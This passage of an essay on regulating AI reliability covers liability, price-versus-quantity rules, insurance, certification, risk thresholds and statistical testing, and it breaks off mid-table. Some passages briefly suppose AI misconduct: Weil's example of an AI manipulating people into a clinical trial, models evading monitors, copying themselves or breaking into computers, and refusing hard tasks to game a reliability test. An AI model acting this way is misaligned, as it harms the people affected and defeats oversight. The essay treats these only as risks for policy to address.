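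Market pressure hardly works when the victim is a stranger. Polinsky and Shavell note that a pizza parlour loses customers if its pizzas poison them, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in one quarter to $23.6 billion in the next. The owner of a website that an AI agent breaks into is in the same position as the pedestrian, as is everyone exposed to a pathogen that a model helped someone make.

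Car safety offers evidence both for and against the idea that customers reward reliability. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026), Ford offered seat belts for $9 in a 1956 safety campaign and gained no advantage over its rivals, which confirmed the industry's view that safety doesn't sell. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let competitors use the design, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. Volvo's success suggests that customers will reward reliability once a company has a reputation for it. But a reputation takes years to build, and a developer may replace its AI model within months.

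Arbel would increase the reward with a tax credit of perhaps 10 per cent for customers who buy certified systems. Certification would concentrate on properties that market prices don't fully reflect, such as resistance to hostile inputs and safeguards against misuse. This would help with failures that customers can't detect, if the certifier can.

### Lawsuits or approval

Shavell (1983) gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know more, which favours liability. Liability can also be cheaper to run because cases go to court only after something has gone wrong. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would not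 be sued.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) makes the comparison exact. Companies in the model differ in how much harm they could do. Each knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are distributed, so it sets one standard for everybody, at the level that would suit a company posing the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company can adjust its care to its own risk, but it minimises

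x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is everything the company owns. A company worth $20 billion that might do $1 trillion of harm behaves as if the harm were at most $20 billion, a fiftieth of the real amount. If q or y is low enough, the regulator's crude standard is better. It is also better if the companies are similar, because one standard then suits them all.

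For AI models, liability fails when harms are very small or very large. Nobody will sue over a $5 mistake, because, as Shavell points out, victims won't bring a lawsuit that costs more than the harm, even when the company could have prevented the harm for a hundredth of its value. Courts can partly correct for missing lawsuits by dividing damages by the fraction of victims who sue. If one in ten sues, the company should pay $50 for each $5 harm that leads to a lawsuit, but no multiplier helps if nobody sues. A pandemic or a long national blackout could cost more than any developer owns. Liability works best for harms between these extremes, such as when an agent deletes a client's records and the client can trace the $2 million loss, prove it and collect damages.

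Because the few developers of frontier models use broadly similar methods, one standard for a shared danger, such as help with biological weapons, would probably not be far wrong for any of them. Their customers' uses vary much more, and a failure rate that is harmless in a game could be intolerable in a pharmacy. A regulator could not keep up with all these uses, whereas a developer facing liability would have reason to find out which ones were costing it money.

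Developers may also underestimate their own risks. In an extension of the 1983 model, the regulator has information about the danger that companies lack, and can raise the standard to make up for their optimism. An AI regulator that received incident reports from every developer might have such information.

In Shavell's model, it is generally best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need on its own, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. But when the probability of a lawsuit (q) or the company's assets (y) are very low, liability adds nothing, and the best standard is the same as if there were no courts. A legislature could therefore set a fairly lenient threshold for failures that lead to lawsuits, but it should not lower the threshold for catastrophes on the assumption that liability will make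 companies exceed it.

### A fixed pass mark or a price for failures

Regulators also have to guess what reliability costs developers. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked how an authority should control something, such as clean air, when it doesn't know the producer's costs. It can order a quantity, or it can set a price and let the producer decide how much to supply. The two methods give the same result if the authority has perfect knowledge, but under uncertainty they lead to different errors.

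Suppose a model fails 20 times in every 1,000 tasks, and each failure does $5 of harm. Each failure costs the developer 50 cents more to remove than the one before. The tenth will cost either $3 or $7, with equal probability, and only the developer will find out which. The regulator therefore expects it to cost $5 and considers a pass mark of ten failures per 1,000 tasks. That pass mark would make the developer remove ten failures in either case. If the regulator instead charges $5 per failure, the developer removes 14 if the tenth costs $3 and six if it costs $7. Those are the right numbers to remove, and on average the charge leaves society $4 better off per 1,000 tasks than the pass mark does.

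Now suppose that, around ten failures, each extra failure does a dollar more harm than the one before, perhaps because the people who correct the errors are getting overwhelmed. The regulator still charges $5, and the developer still removes either 14 failures or six. But stopping at six is now a serious mistake, because the failures left in place do up to $9 of harm each. The pass mark is now $4 better than the charge.

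Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price covers both cases:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″².

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs (4 in the example), C″ is how fast the cost of removing another failure rises (0.5), and B″ is how fast the benefit of removing another failure changes (0 in the first case and −1 in the second). If that benefit changes faster than the cost, a fixed quantity is better than a price. Weitzman gives the example of a river that pollution is about to make unfit for swimming. A little more pollution would do a great deal of damage, so the authority should fix the amount rather than set a price and let the polluter choose how much to emit.

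For most everyday AI mistakes, such as quoting a wrong fare, the ten-thousandth does about as much harm as the first. That favours charging for failures. A fixed limit is safer for catastrophic failures, because a model that is slightly too likely to help with a weapon, or slightly too good at evading its monitors, could cause a disaster that no payment would undo.

Two more of Weitzman's points favour a pass mark for frontier models. A price has an extra advantage when many producers have unrelated costs, because those that can improve cheaply do most of the improving. That advantage is small when there are only a handful of developers using similar methods. A price also works less well when officials can easily check whether a producer meets a standard but can't easily measure the harm. His example is an open-pit mine, where an inspector can see which anti-pollution equipment is in use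 but can't measure everything that seeps into the ground. Similarly, an evaluator can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests much more easily than anyone can trace what users did with the answers.

### Strict liability and near misses

US courts mostly apply negligence law, under which a developer pays for harm only if it was careless. The law professor Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts would rarely hold an AI developer liable if it followed standard practice. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so large. With an AI developer, a court would likewise ask whether it had run the usual tests, and probably not whether it should have released the model at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, a developer could follow every established practice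 and still release a dangerous one.

Shavell's survey supports this reasoning. A negligence rule can lead companies to take the right amount of care, but they may still do too much of a dangerous activity, because a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. The rule also fails to give companies the right incentives for anything that courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. Strict liability covers all of these decisions, and the court has to observe only the harm.

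Weil answers the objection that strict liability would slow innovation by arguing that it would hold back a model only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. But this is true only if the developer can collect most of the benefits through its prices. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits, earn its developer $1 billion before damages, and cause $2 billion of expected harm. The public would gain from its release, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $1 billion and so would keep it off the market.

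Weil recognises that liability can't deter a harm too large for the company to pay for, so he proposes punitive damages for near misses. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover those injuries. Weil would also charge the company for the risk that a more cunning system with the same fault would have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

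This could work only if enough near misses occur for each catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and a developer could pay at most $10 billion, including its insurance. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, courts could recover the full amount by charging $1 billion for each near miss. With only ten, they would have to charge $100 billion for each, and the developer would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the first charge. Weil would consider FDA-style approval as a backstop if there turned out to be strong reasons to expect few near misses.

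The agent incidents of 2026 suggest that small warnings are fairly common, but nobody can tell from them how many such warnings would precede a catastrophe. Courts would also have to estimate the damages from a disaster that didn't happen. And a developer that might owe $1 billion for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, so the scheme would need compulsory incident reporting with penalties for concealment.

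Weil concedes that developers would do too little safety research even under a perfect liability rule, because competitors can use the results without paying for them. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies, and Arbel suggests a tax credit like the one that drew drug companies into research on rare diseases. It is hard to decide which work should qualify, because scores on safety tests tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway.

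### Insurance, bonds and levies

Compulsory insurance would make sure that victims could collect. Its effect on models' reliability would depend on what insurers could observe. In Shavell's account, an insurer that can see how much a company spends on care, x, sets the premium at the expected harm, p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it would cause. The company then pays x + p(x)h, which equals its expected cost without insurance, so it has the same reason to be careful. If the insurer can't see the care, full cover would remove that reason. The usual result is partial cover, and companies take less care than they should.

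An AI insurer would therefore need good evidence about each model's failure rate, and Weil expects insurers to rely on the same kinds of evaluation as regulators. That evidence is poor for rare disasters. If an insurer knew only that the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim was between one in 1,000 and one in 20, its expected yearly cost would be between $1 million and $50 million. The insurer might base its premium on the higher figure or refuse to offer a policy.

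In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, as well as doctors and day-care centres, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get it at all, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). If the law had made insurance a condition of sale, the businesses that insurers refused would have had to shut down. Compulsory insurance for AI models could become an approval rule in the same way, with underwriters deciding how reliable a model must be before it can be sold.

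A bond avoids the need for an insurer. Victims can collect even if the company fails, but only up to the amount of the bond. If a developer deposits $1 billion that would have earned 8 per cent elsewhere, it loses $80 million a year however reliable its model is. A large company can bear that fixed cost more easily than a small one. The bond gives the developer a reason to make its model more reliable only because it could forfeit the deposit.

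A levy would charge for expected harm, whether or not anyone had suffered it. The airline's model fails on 1 per cent of answers and each failure does $5 of harm, so the levy would be five cents per answer. Shavell notes that such a charge doesn't require a company to own enough to cover the worst accident. It also doesn't depend on victims going to court, so it would suit the small, frequent failures that liability misses.

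A levy's weakness is that an official has to measure the failure rate and estimate the harm. This seems possible for wrong answers about fares. But if a $1 trillion catastrophe has a yearly probability somewhere between one in a million and one in a hundred, the correct levy could be anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion a year.

### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball would replace some liability with private certification. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards, and a developer could opt for a yearly audit by one of them. A certified developer could not be sued when its customers misused its models to hurt someone, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

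Certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of that certifier's clients would lose their protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But the penalty is so broad that the commission might hesitate to use it, especially if most of the industry had chosen the same certifier.

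Ball's main argument against liability for misuse is that AI is becoming a platform, like electricity or the telephone network. Ball reasons that the victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and a developer can't be expected to pay for everything people do with AI. Ball adds that victims receive only about half the money awarded in US injury cases, compared with about 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. The comparison with telephones is reasonable for a model that tidies up a fraudster's letter, but much less convincing for an agent that finds the victims, writes to them and collects the money, because the developer could have trained the agent to refuse.

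The proposal would also do little to make models more reliable in the everyday sense of giving correct answers. It protects developers only from liability for misuse by customers, so they would keep any liability they already have for wrong answers and would remain liable for a model that escaped during testing. Shavell's result that regulation and liability generally work best together gives reason to doubt that the proposal would work well even for misuse. A certified developer with full protection would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required.

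Ball offers a variation that would keep some of that incentive. It would protect developers from liability only for incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Developers would remain liable for the largest harms, which they are least able to pay for, but that liability would still matter to a company with tens of billions of dollars.

How many developers would seek certification depends on the liability they would face without it. If Weil is right that negligence law rarely holds developers liable when they follow standard practice, protection from negligence claims is worth little, and few developers would accept yearly audits to get it. Stricter liability for uncertified developers would make certification more attractive.

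### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Most AI products pass through at least two companies. One builds a general model, and another adapts it for a hospital, a bank or a law firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

The model has two players, a generalist and a specialist, who move in a fixed order:

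1. The regulator announces the minimum level for each player.
2. The generalist decides how much to invest in the technology's performance and safety, or drops out.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add, or drops out.
4. The product goes on sale, and the two players share the revenue in agreed proportions.

In the simplest case, each unit of safety in the finished product earns one unit of revenue, which the players split equally, and each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each player profits most by adding 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. The generalist's profit from safety is then its 0.25 share of the revenue minus its cost of 0.0625, or 0.1875.

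Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which the unregulated product already exceeds. The generalist knows that if it adds nothing, the specialist will have to supply the whole 0.4 to stay in business. The generalist then collects half of 0.4, or 0.2, without investing anything. That is more than the 0.1875 it gets by investing, so it stops investing in safety, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

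In this example, a minimum that applies only to the specialist lowers the product's safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. Smaller minimums change nothing, and larger ones raise safety, although the specialist may have to do all the safety work.

| Minimum required | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
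| 0.6 from the specialist | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 from the generalist, 1.0 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last row is the most encouraging. Safety doubles, and each player's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A mutual promise to invest more would not have achieved this without a rule to make it binding. Once the generalist had invested, the specialist would have gained by adding less, and the generalist would have expected that.

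Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever costs follow this general quadratic form and both players would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. Such a rule can still backfire when the players negotiate how to share the revenue. A rule on the generalist alone never backfires in the model.

The analysis relies on strong assumptions: there is mostly one company at each stage, safety is a single number, and the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. Competition between generalists might stop any one of them from cutting its investment, because specialists could buy from another.

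The result also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so no minimum could reduce it. A minimum could therefore backfire mainly where the market already rewards reliability, as it might when hospitals buy diagnostic software and check its results. If a regulator set an easy standard for the hospital's supplier and none for the company that built the underlying model, the software could end up less reliable than it would be without a rule. The main federal and Californian proposals mostly avoid this mistake because they apply to the developers of frontier models, who are the generalists here.

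## How a threshold could be set

Economic models of regulation treat safety as a single number that an official can measure, but someone first has to define that number by deciding, for example, which failures count and whether the limit applies per task or per year. These decisions can affect how strict a rule is more than the value chosen for the limit does.

### What to count

Suppose 1,000 airline passengers each ask a model one question. The model quotes four wrong fares, refuses 20 questions it could have answered, and gets one answer right by looking in another passenger's booking. Its failure rate is 0.4 per cent if only wrong answers count, 0.5 per cent if the breach of privacy counts too, and 2.5 per cent if the refusals also count. If the maximum failure rate were 1 per cent, the developer could sell the model under the first two definitions of failure but not the third.

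If a reliability test ignores refusals, a developer can pass it by making its model refuse anything difficult. If the test counts a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer, the model does no worse by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. Setting one limit on wrong answers and a looser one on needless refusals would avoid both problems, though an evaluator would have to judge which refusals were needless.

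Pan and colleagues say that a claim of reliability must cover hostile conditions, among others. Suppose a model reveals private data in one in 10,000 conversations with ordinary users and in one in ten with people trying to extract it. If one user in a thousand is hostile, the overall rate is about two in 10,000, and hostile users cause half of the leaks. If a trick that works spreads online and one user in a hundred becomes hostile, the rate rises to 11 in 10,000, even though the model is the same. Misuse therefore needs its own limit, because an average over all users depends on how many are attackers.

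A measured failure rate also applies to only one version of a system. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever they change a prompt, a tool or a workflow, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. A rule would have to specify which changes require a new approval. If no changes did, a company could get one version approved and sell another.

### Per task, per hour or per year

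Pan and colleagues note that engineers can measure an AI system's exposure to failure in miles, hours of work or uses of a software tool. The choice of unit affects how systems compare. Two agents that each fail once in 1,000 tasks are equally reliable per task. But if the first spends five minutes on a task and the second spends eight hours, the first fails about every 83 hours and the second every 8,000, which makes the second almost 100 times as reliable per hour. A customer who buys finished jobs would care about the rate per task, while somebody supervising an agent that runs a power station would care about the rate per hour. A developer can also easily game a limit per task by dividing one job into 50 small tasks and reporting one failure in 50 instead of one in one.

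A limit per task or per hour does not cap the total number of failures, which grows with use.

| Requests a day | One failure in 1,000 | One failure in 1 million | One failure in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 a day | One every 100 days | One every 274 years |
| 1 million | 1,000 a day | One a day | One every 2.7 years |
| 1 billion | 1 million a day | 1,000 a day | One a day |

An AI model that handles a billion requests a day and fails severely once in a billion requests would have about one severe failure a day. In American aviation, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the chance of a fault that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at that limit would average one such fault every 20 years. To match that, the AI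 model would have to fail severely no more than once in 7.3 trillion requests, a rate far too low to measure by direct testing.

A model's measured failure rate depends on which requests the rule counts, because most requests give it no opportunity to do severe harm. If only one request in a million is dangerous, for example because it involves control of industrial equipment, then one severe failure per billion requests is one per thousand dangerous requests. If the rule counted all requests, a developer could make its model look safer by adding millions of users who ask for recipes.

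A limit per year covers the total, but it needs boundaries in time and place. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies' planning, but note that it would exclude a biological weapon that took several years to develop. US nuclear rules cover the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. An AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world, so its limit may need to apply worldwide.

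The drafters must also decide whether to set one limit for all dangers or one for each. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million, about the same as the three combined. If an AI regulator instead replaced a single limit with separate limits of the same size for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, it would triple the total risk that a model was allowed to pose.

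### Small failures and large ones

Averaging all harms together can hide the risk of a catastrophe. A rule might allow one cent of expected harm per task. If a model quotes a wrong fare once in 1,000 tasks, and each error does $5 of harm, that adds half a cent. Deleting a $2 million database once in a billion tasks adds 0.2 cents, and a one-in-10^15 chance per task of a $1 trillion catastrophe adds 0.1 cents. The total is 0.8 cents, so the model passes. But at a billion tasks a day, the yearly chance of that catastrophe is about one in 2,700.

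Regulators in other industries often avoid this by setting a different limit for each level of severity. They can draw these limits as a downward-sloping line on an F/N diagram, which has the number of deaths along the bottom and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people up the side. An activity fails if any part of its own curve lies above the line. For instance, the line might allow an accident with ten deaths once in 10,000 years. If it also allows one with 100 deaths once in 100,000 years, the expected number of deaths from each is the same, one per thousand years. Allowing the larger accident only once in a million years would make the rule ten times stricter about deaths that happen together.

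When estimates are too rough for a chart, regulators can use a grid of likelihood and severity categories. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes an international engineering standard that calls a failure "frequent" if its yearly chance is above one in 1,000 and "incredible" if it is below one in 10 million. A failure is "critical" if it kills one person and "catastrophic" if it kills several. These categories would treat an accident that killed three people as no more severe than one that killed three million, so a rule for frontier models would need more categories for the deadliest accidents.

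Adding up harms involves a moral choice, even when the harms are easy to count. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites an example from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Most people would think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. If harm were measured only by lost time, an AI model that wastes a minute for each of a million people would do as much harm as one whose false evidence sends an innocent person to prison for nearly two years.

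### Ways to choose the number

The simplest threshold is an absolute limit, such as one wrong answer in 1,000. China already uses numerical pass marks for some chatbot answers. Companies know the limit in advance, and Koessler and colleagues argue that this stops them from persuading themselves that whatever risk they have just measured is acceptable. Choosing the limit is difficult. Their review of other industries found that regulators look at the risks people accept in activities such as driving, compare costs with benefits, or copy other regulators, as most seem to have done. Many set the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year, but the limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. An AI regulator that wanted to copy a limit would have to choose among figures that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

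The threshold could be based on how often a competent human makes mistakes at the same task, which avoids the need for a single figure for all uses. If pharmacists give dangerous advice once in 2,000 questions and a model does so once in 5,000, keeping the model off the market leaves patients worse off. However, thousands of pharmacists make different mistakes, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so using a second copy to check the first adds less protection than a second pharmacist would. The right comparison is also unclear for patients who have no pharmacist to ask, and for an attack that no human could carry out.

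Comparing the model with those already on sale is easier to do fairly, because an evaluator can give the old and new models the same tests, and flaws in the tests will partly cancel out. It also makes little sense to ban a model for giving help that people can get from its competitors. But the comparison lets standards slip. If each new model may be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth new model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. They also want regulators to express any increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

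A limit that tightens on a schedule, as in the MIT brief of 2023, gives developers time to improve. Halving the permitted failure rate every year would lower it from one in 100 to one in 3,200 after five years. But if use also doubled every year, the number of failures would stay the same. Legislators would have to predict how fast reliability can improve, and if they were too optimistic, they would probably postpone the deadline.

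Setting a separate limit for each use would best match the limit to the possible harm. US oil and gas facilities already work this way, and must meet stricter limits on the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. But a developer sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and game studios, and can't always tell what customers do with it. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes licences graded by capability instead. Developers of weak systems would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable systems would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety before building them.

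For everyday mistakes, the best limit is probably one set separately for each use, based on how well competent people do the same work. The company that sells the finished product could be responsible for meeting that limit, provided the developer of the underlying model also had to meet a minimum. For catastrophes, an absolute yearly limit on each model, covering all its uses, makes more sense, because there is no acceptable human rate to use as a baseline.

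A regulator can also set two limits instead of one. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, British safety law requires the operator to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose model fell between the limits would have to make any inexpensive improvement available, which a single threshold would not require. Critics say this approach is vague and can make companies too cautious.

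### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, at which the developer must add safeguards before going ahead. Capability is easier to test but only a rough guide to risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

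Their main recommendation is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, in three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model could lead to the harm.
3. Work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.

Ten groups a year, for example, might ask a capable model for help with such an attack. If the safeguards fail for one group in 1,000, and one in 100 of the groups that get help succeeds, the yearly risk is 10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. That is ten times the limit of one in 100,000. Safeguards that failed for only one group in 10,000 would bring the risk down to the limit. Evaluators could then test whether a model can give the help and how often its safeguards fail, without estimating the chance of a disaster each time. But if 100 groups a year asked for help, a capable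 model whose safeguards failed for one group in 10,000 would still exceed the limit tenfold.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting with risk. It directs attention to the harm itself, and it lets officials set limits for hacking and biological weapons in the same units, so companies don't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. It also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards. But they acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose technology, and that a company whose sales depend on a low estimate will be tempted to produce one. To make the estimate harder to manipulate, a regulator could have different assessors estimate the separate stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single assessor controls the result.

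They advise regulators to use training compute only to decide which models need a closer look, and to use capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. Until risk estimates improve, they should "inform" decisions but not determine them. For example, exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to carry out more tests, or to notify its board or the regulator, who might be able to veto the release.

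This is a strong argument against making the right to sell a model depend solely on an estimated chance of catastrophe. It is much weaker against a limit on everyday failures, such as wrong fares, which are common enough to count. The capability threshold also has an advantage for weaker models, because a developer that can show its model is unable to help make a pathogen doesn't need to estimate how many terrorists would ask it for help.

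### One in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has said that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", judged against the background risk from asteroids and similar events. He gave the figure in December 2025 in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

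Russell also compares AI with nuclear power. At a conference in Munich, reported in Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he said that we accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. He argued that an AI developer should likewise have to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit. His nuclear figure is stricter than the American requirement for reactor designs, which *Affirmative safety* gives as less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years. A country with 100 reactors at that limit would expect one case a century.

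Some AI executives put the extinction risk near one in ten, which Russell calls ten million times too high. That overstates the gap, because his limit is yearly and their estimates aren't. Spread over 20 years, a one-in-ten risk is about half a per cent a year, or 500,000 times Russell's limit. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a lower estimate in March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. AI's share is about 0.04 per cent a year, or 40,000 times the limit. These estimates are for AI as a whole, so a regulator would have to decide how much of the risk to attribute to the one model it was considering.

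Other ways of reasoning give very different limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. If AI saved a million lives a year, a planner who counted only expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive would accept a yearly risk of up to one in 8,000. A planner who also cared about future generations would accept much less. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper about physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth, argues for a limit far below one in 10^15 a year. It starts from British radiation policy, which rules out a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people, and scales that limit to the whole population.

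Russell's figure lies between these two, and there is no particular reason to think it is exactly right. But half a per cent a year exceeds all three limits, and so does 0.04 per cent, so anyone who believes either estimate has little reason to argue about the exact threshold.

A more serious objection is that nobody can make a reliable estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so each published figure is a personal judgement. Russell concedes in the testimony that an estimate is very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. According to Russell, developers conclude that the law shouldn't require an estimate.

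Russell (2024) rejects that conclusion. In a talk, *AI*, he said that the companies' inability to make confident statements about safety was "not the human race's problem", because they had chosen a technology that made such statements impossible. He compared them to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers, and asks for certification even though the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. On this view, a company that can't estimate the risk should not get approval, and should look for a design it can analyse.

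The reply is convincing about who should bear the burden of proof. A drug company can't get a medicine approved by saying that its side effects are impossible to study. But if no developer of a frontier model can meet the requirement, it amounts to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. Russell's case for the requirement would be stronger if an alternative were ready, but in the same talk he said that systems designed to be provably beneficial were still some distance away.

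Russell has also suggested a more practical limit, which would require developers to prove that their systems won't cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. An evaluator can observe these actions but could not observe human extinction. Each action could have its own limit. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of an online session, reports Russell as saying that a system impersonating a human once a month might be acceptable.

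### Who should decide

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to define them. Russell goes further, telling Agence France-Presse that governments fail in their duty if they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

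Elected legislators should decide how much risk is acceptable, because engineers have the expertise to estimate a risk but no special authority over how much of it other people should bear. Legislators could set the acceptable yearly risk for each level of harm and leave a technical agency to turn it into tests. The agency would also need information from developers, who know what their models can do, and from governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Public consultation can help too, and America's nuclear regulator used it when setting its safety goals in the 1980s. A national legislature would still be accepting some of the risk on behalf of foreigners who can't vote in its elections.

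*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and making the rules more specific over time. Meanwhile, regulators would supervise companies closely and build up their own expertise. This approach makes sense for testing methods, which may be out of date within a year, but it is less persuasive for the acceptable level of harm, which companies would set for themselves until the rules became specific.

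Polls show broad support in the United States for checks before release. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. It found that 89 per cent supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 11 per cent opposed it. Respondents could not answer that they were unsure, which probably raised both figures.

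Support also extends to Republicans, whose party leaders have often favoured lighter regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) asked 750 Republican voters in May 2026 to imagine that national security experts had found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat in a new AI system. It asked whether the federal government should then have "authority to delay public release until those risks are addressed". Eighty-one per cent said yes, 8 per cent said no and 10 per cent were unsure. The question assumes that experts have already identified the danger, which is the hardest part of applying a threshold, and does not mention any drawbacks of delay.

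Neither question asked people how much risk they would accept. *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, offered a more difficult choice between mandatory safety standards and an outright ban on more powerful systems. Sixty-six per cent preferred the standards and 21 per cent preferred the ban. This result shows support for a threshold that developers can meet, but a limit of one in 100 million would, for now, be closer to the ban.

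## How a developer could prove that a model meets the threshold

Suppose a law forbids the sale of any model that fails more than 1 per cent of its tasks. A developer could give its model a sample of tasks and count the failures, but luck affects the count. A model that fails 2 per cent of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of completing 50 tasks without a mistake. The law would therefore have to specify both the limit and how much evidence is enough to show that a model meets it.

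### How many tests

If a model fails each task with probability p, and its failures are independent of one another, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly ask for 95 per cent confidence. Here that means making the test long enough that a model exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean result. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

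p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other machines, puts this upper bound at 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50. Getting the bound below 1 per cent takes 299 such trials, getting it below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and getting it below one in a million takes about three million.

The 299-task test rejects most models that meet the threshold only narrowly. A model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the legal limit, has a 22 per cent chance of passing (0.995^299). Even a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would be rejected about a quarter of the time. A longer test can allow a few failures, which gives models that meet the threshold a much better chance of passing without making it easier for those that don't.

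| Tasks in the test | Failures allowed | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 1% | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 0.5% |
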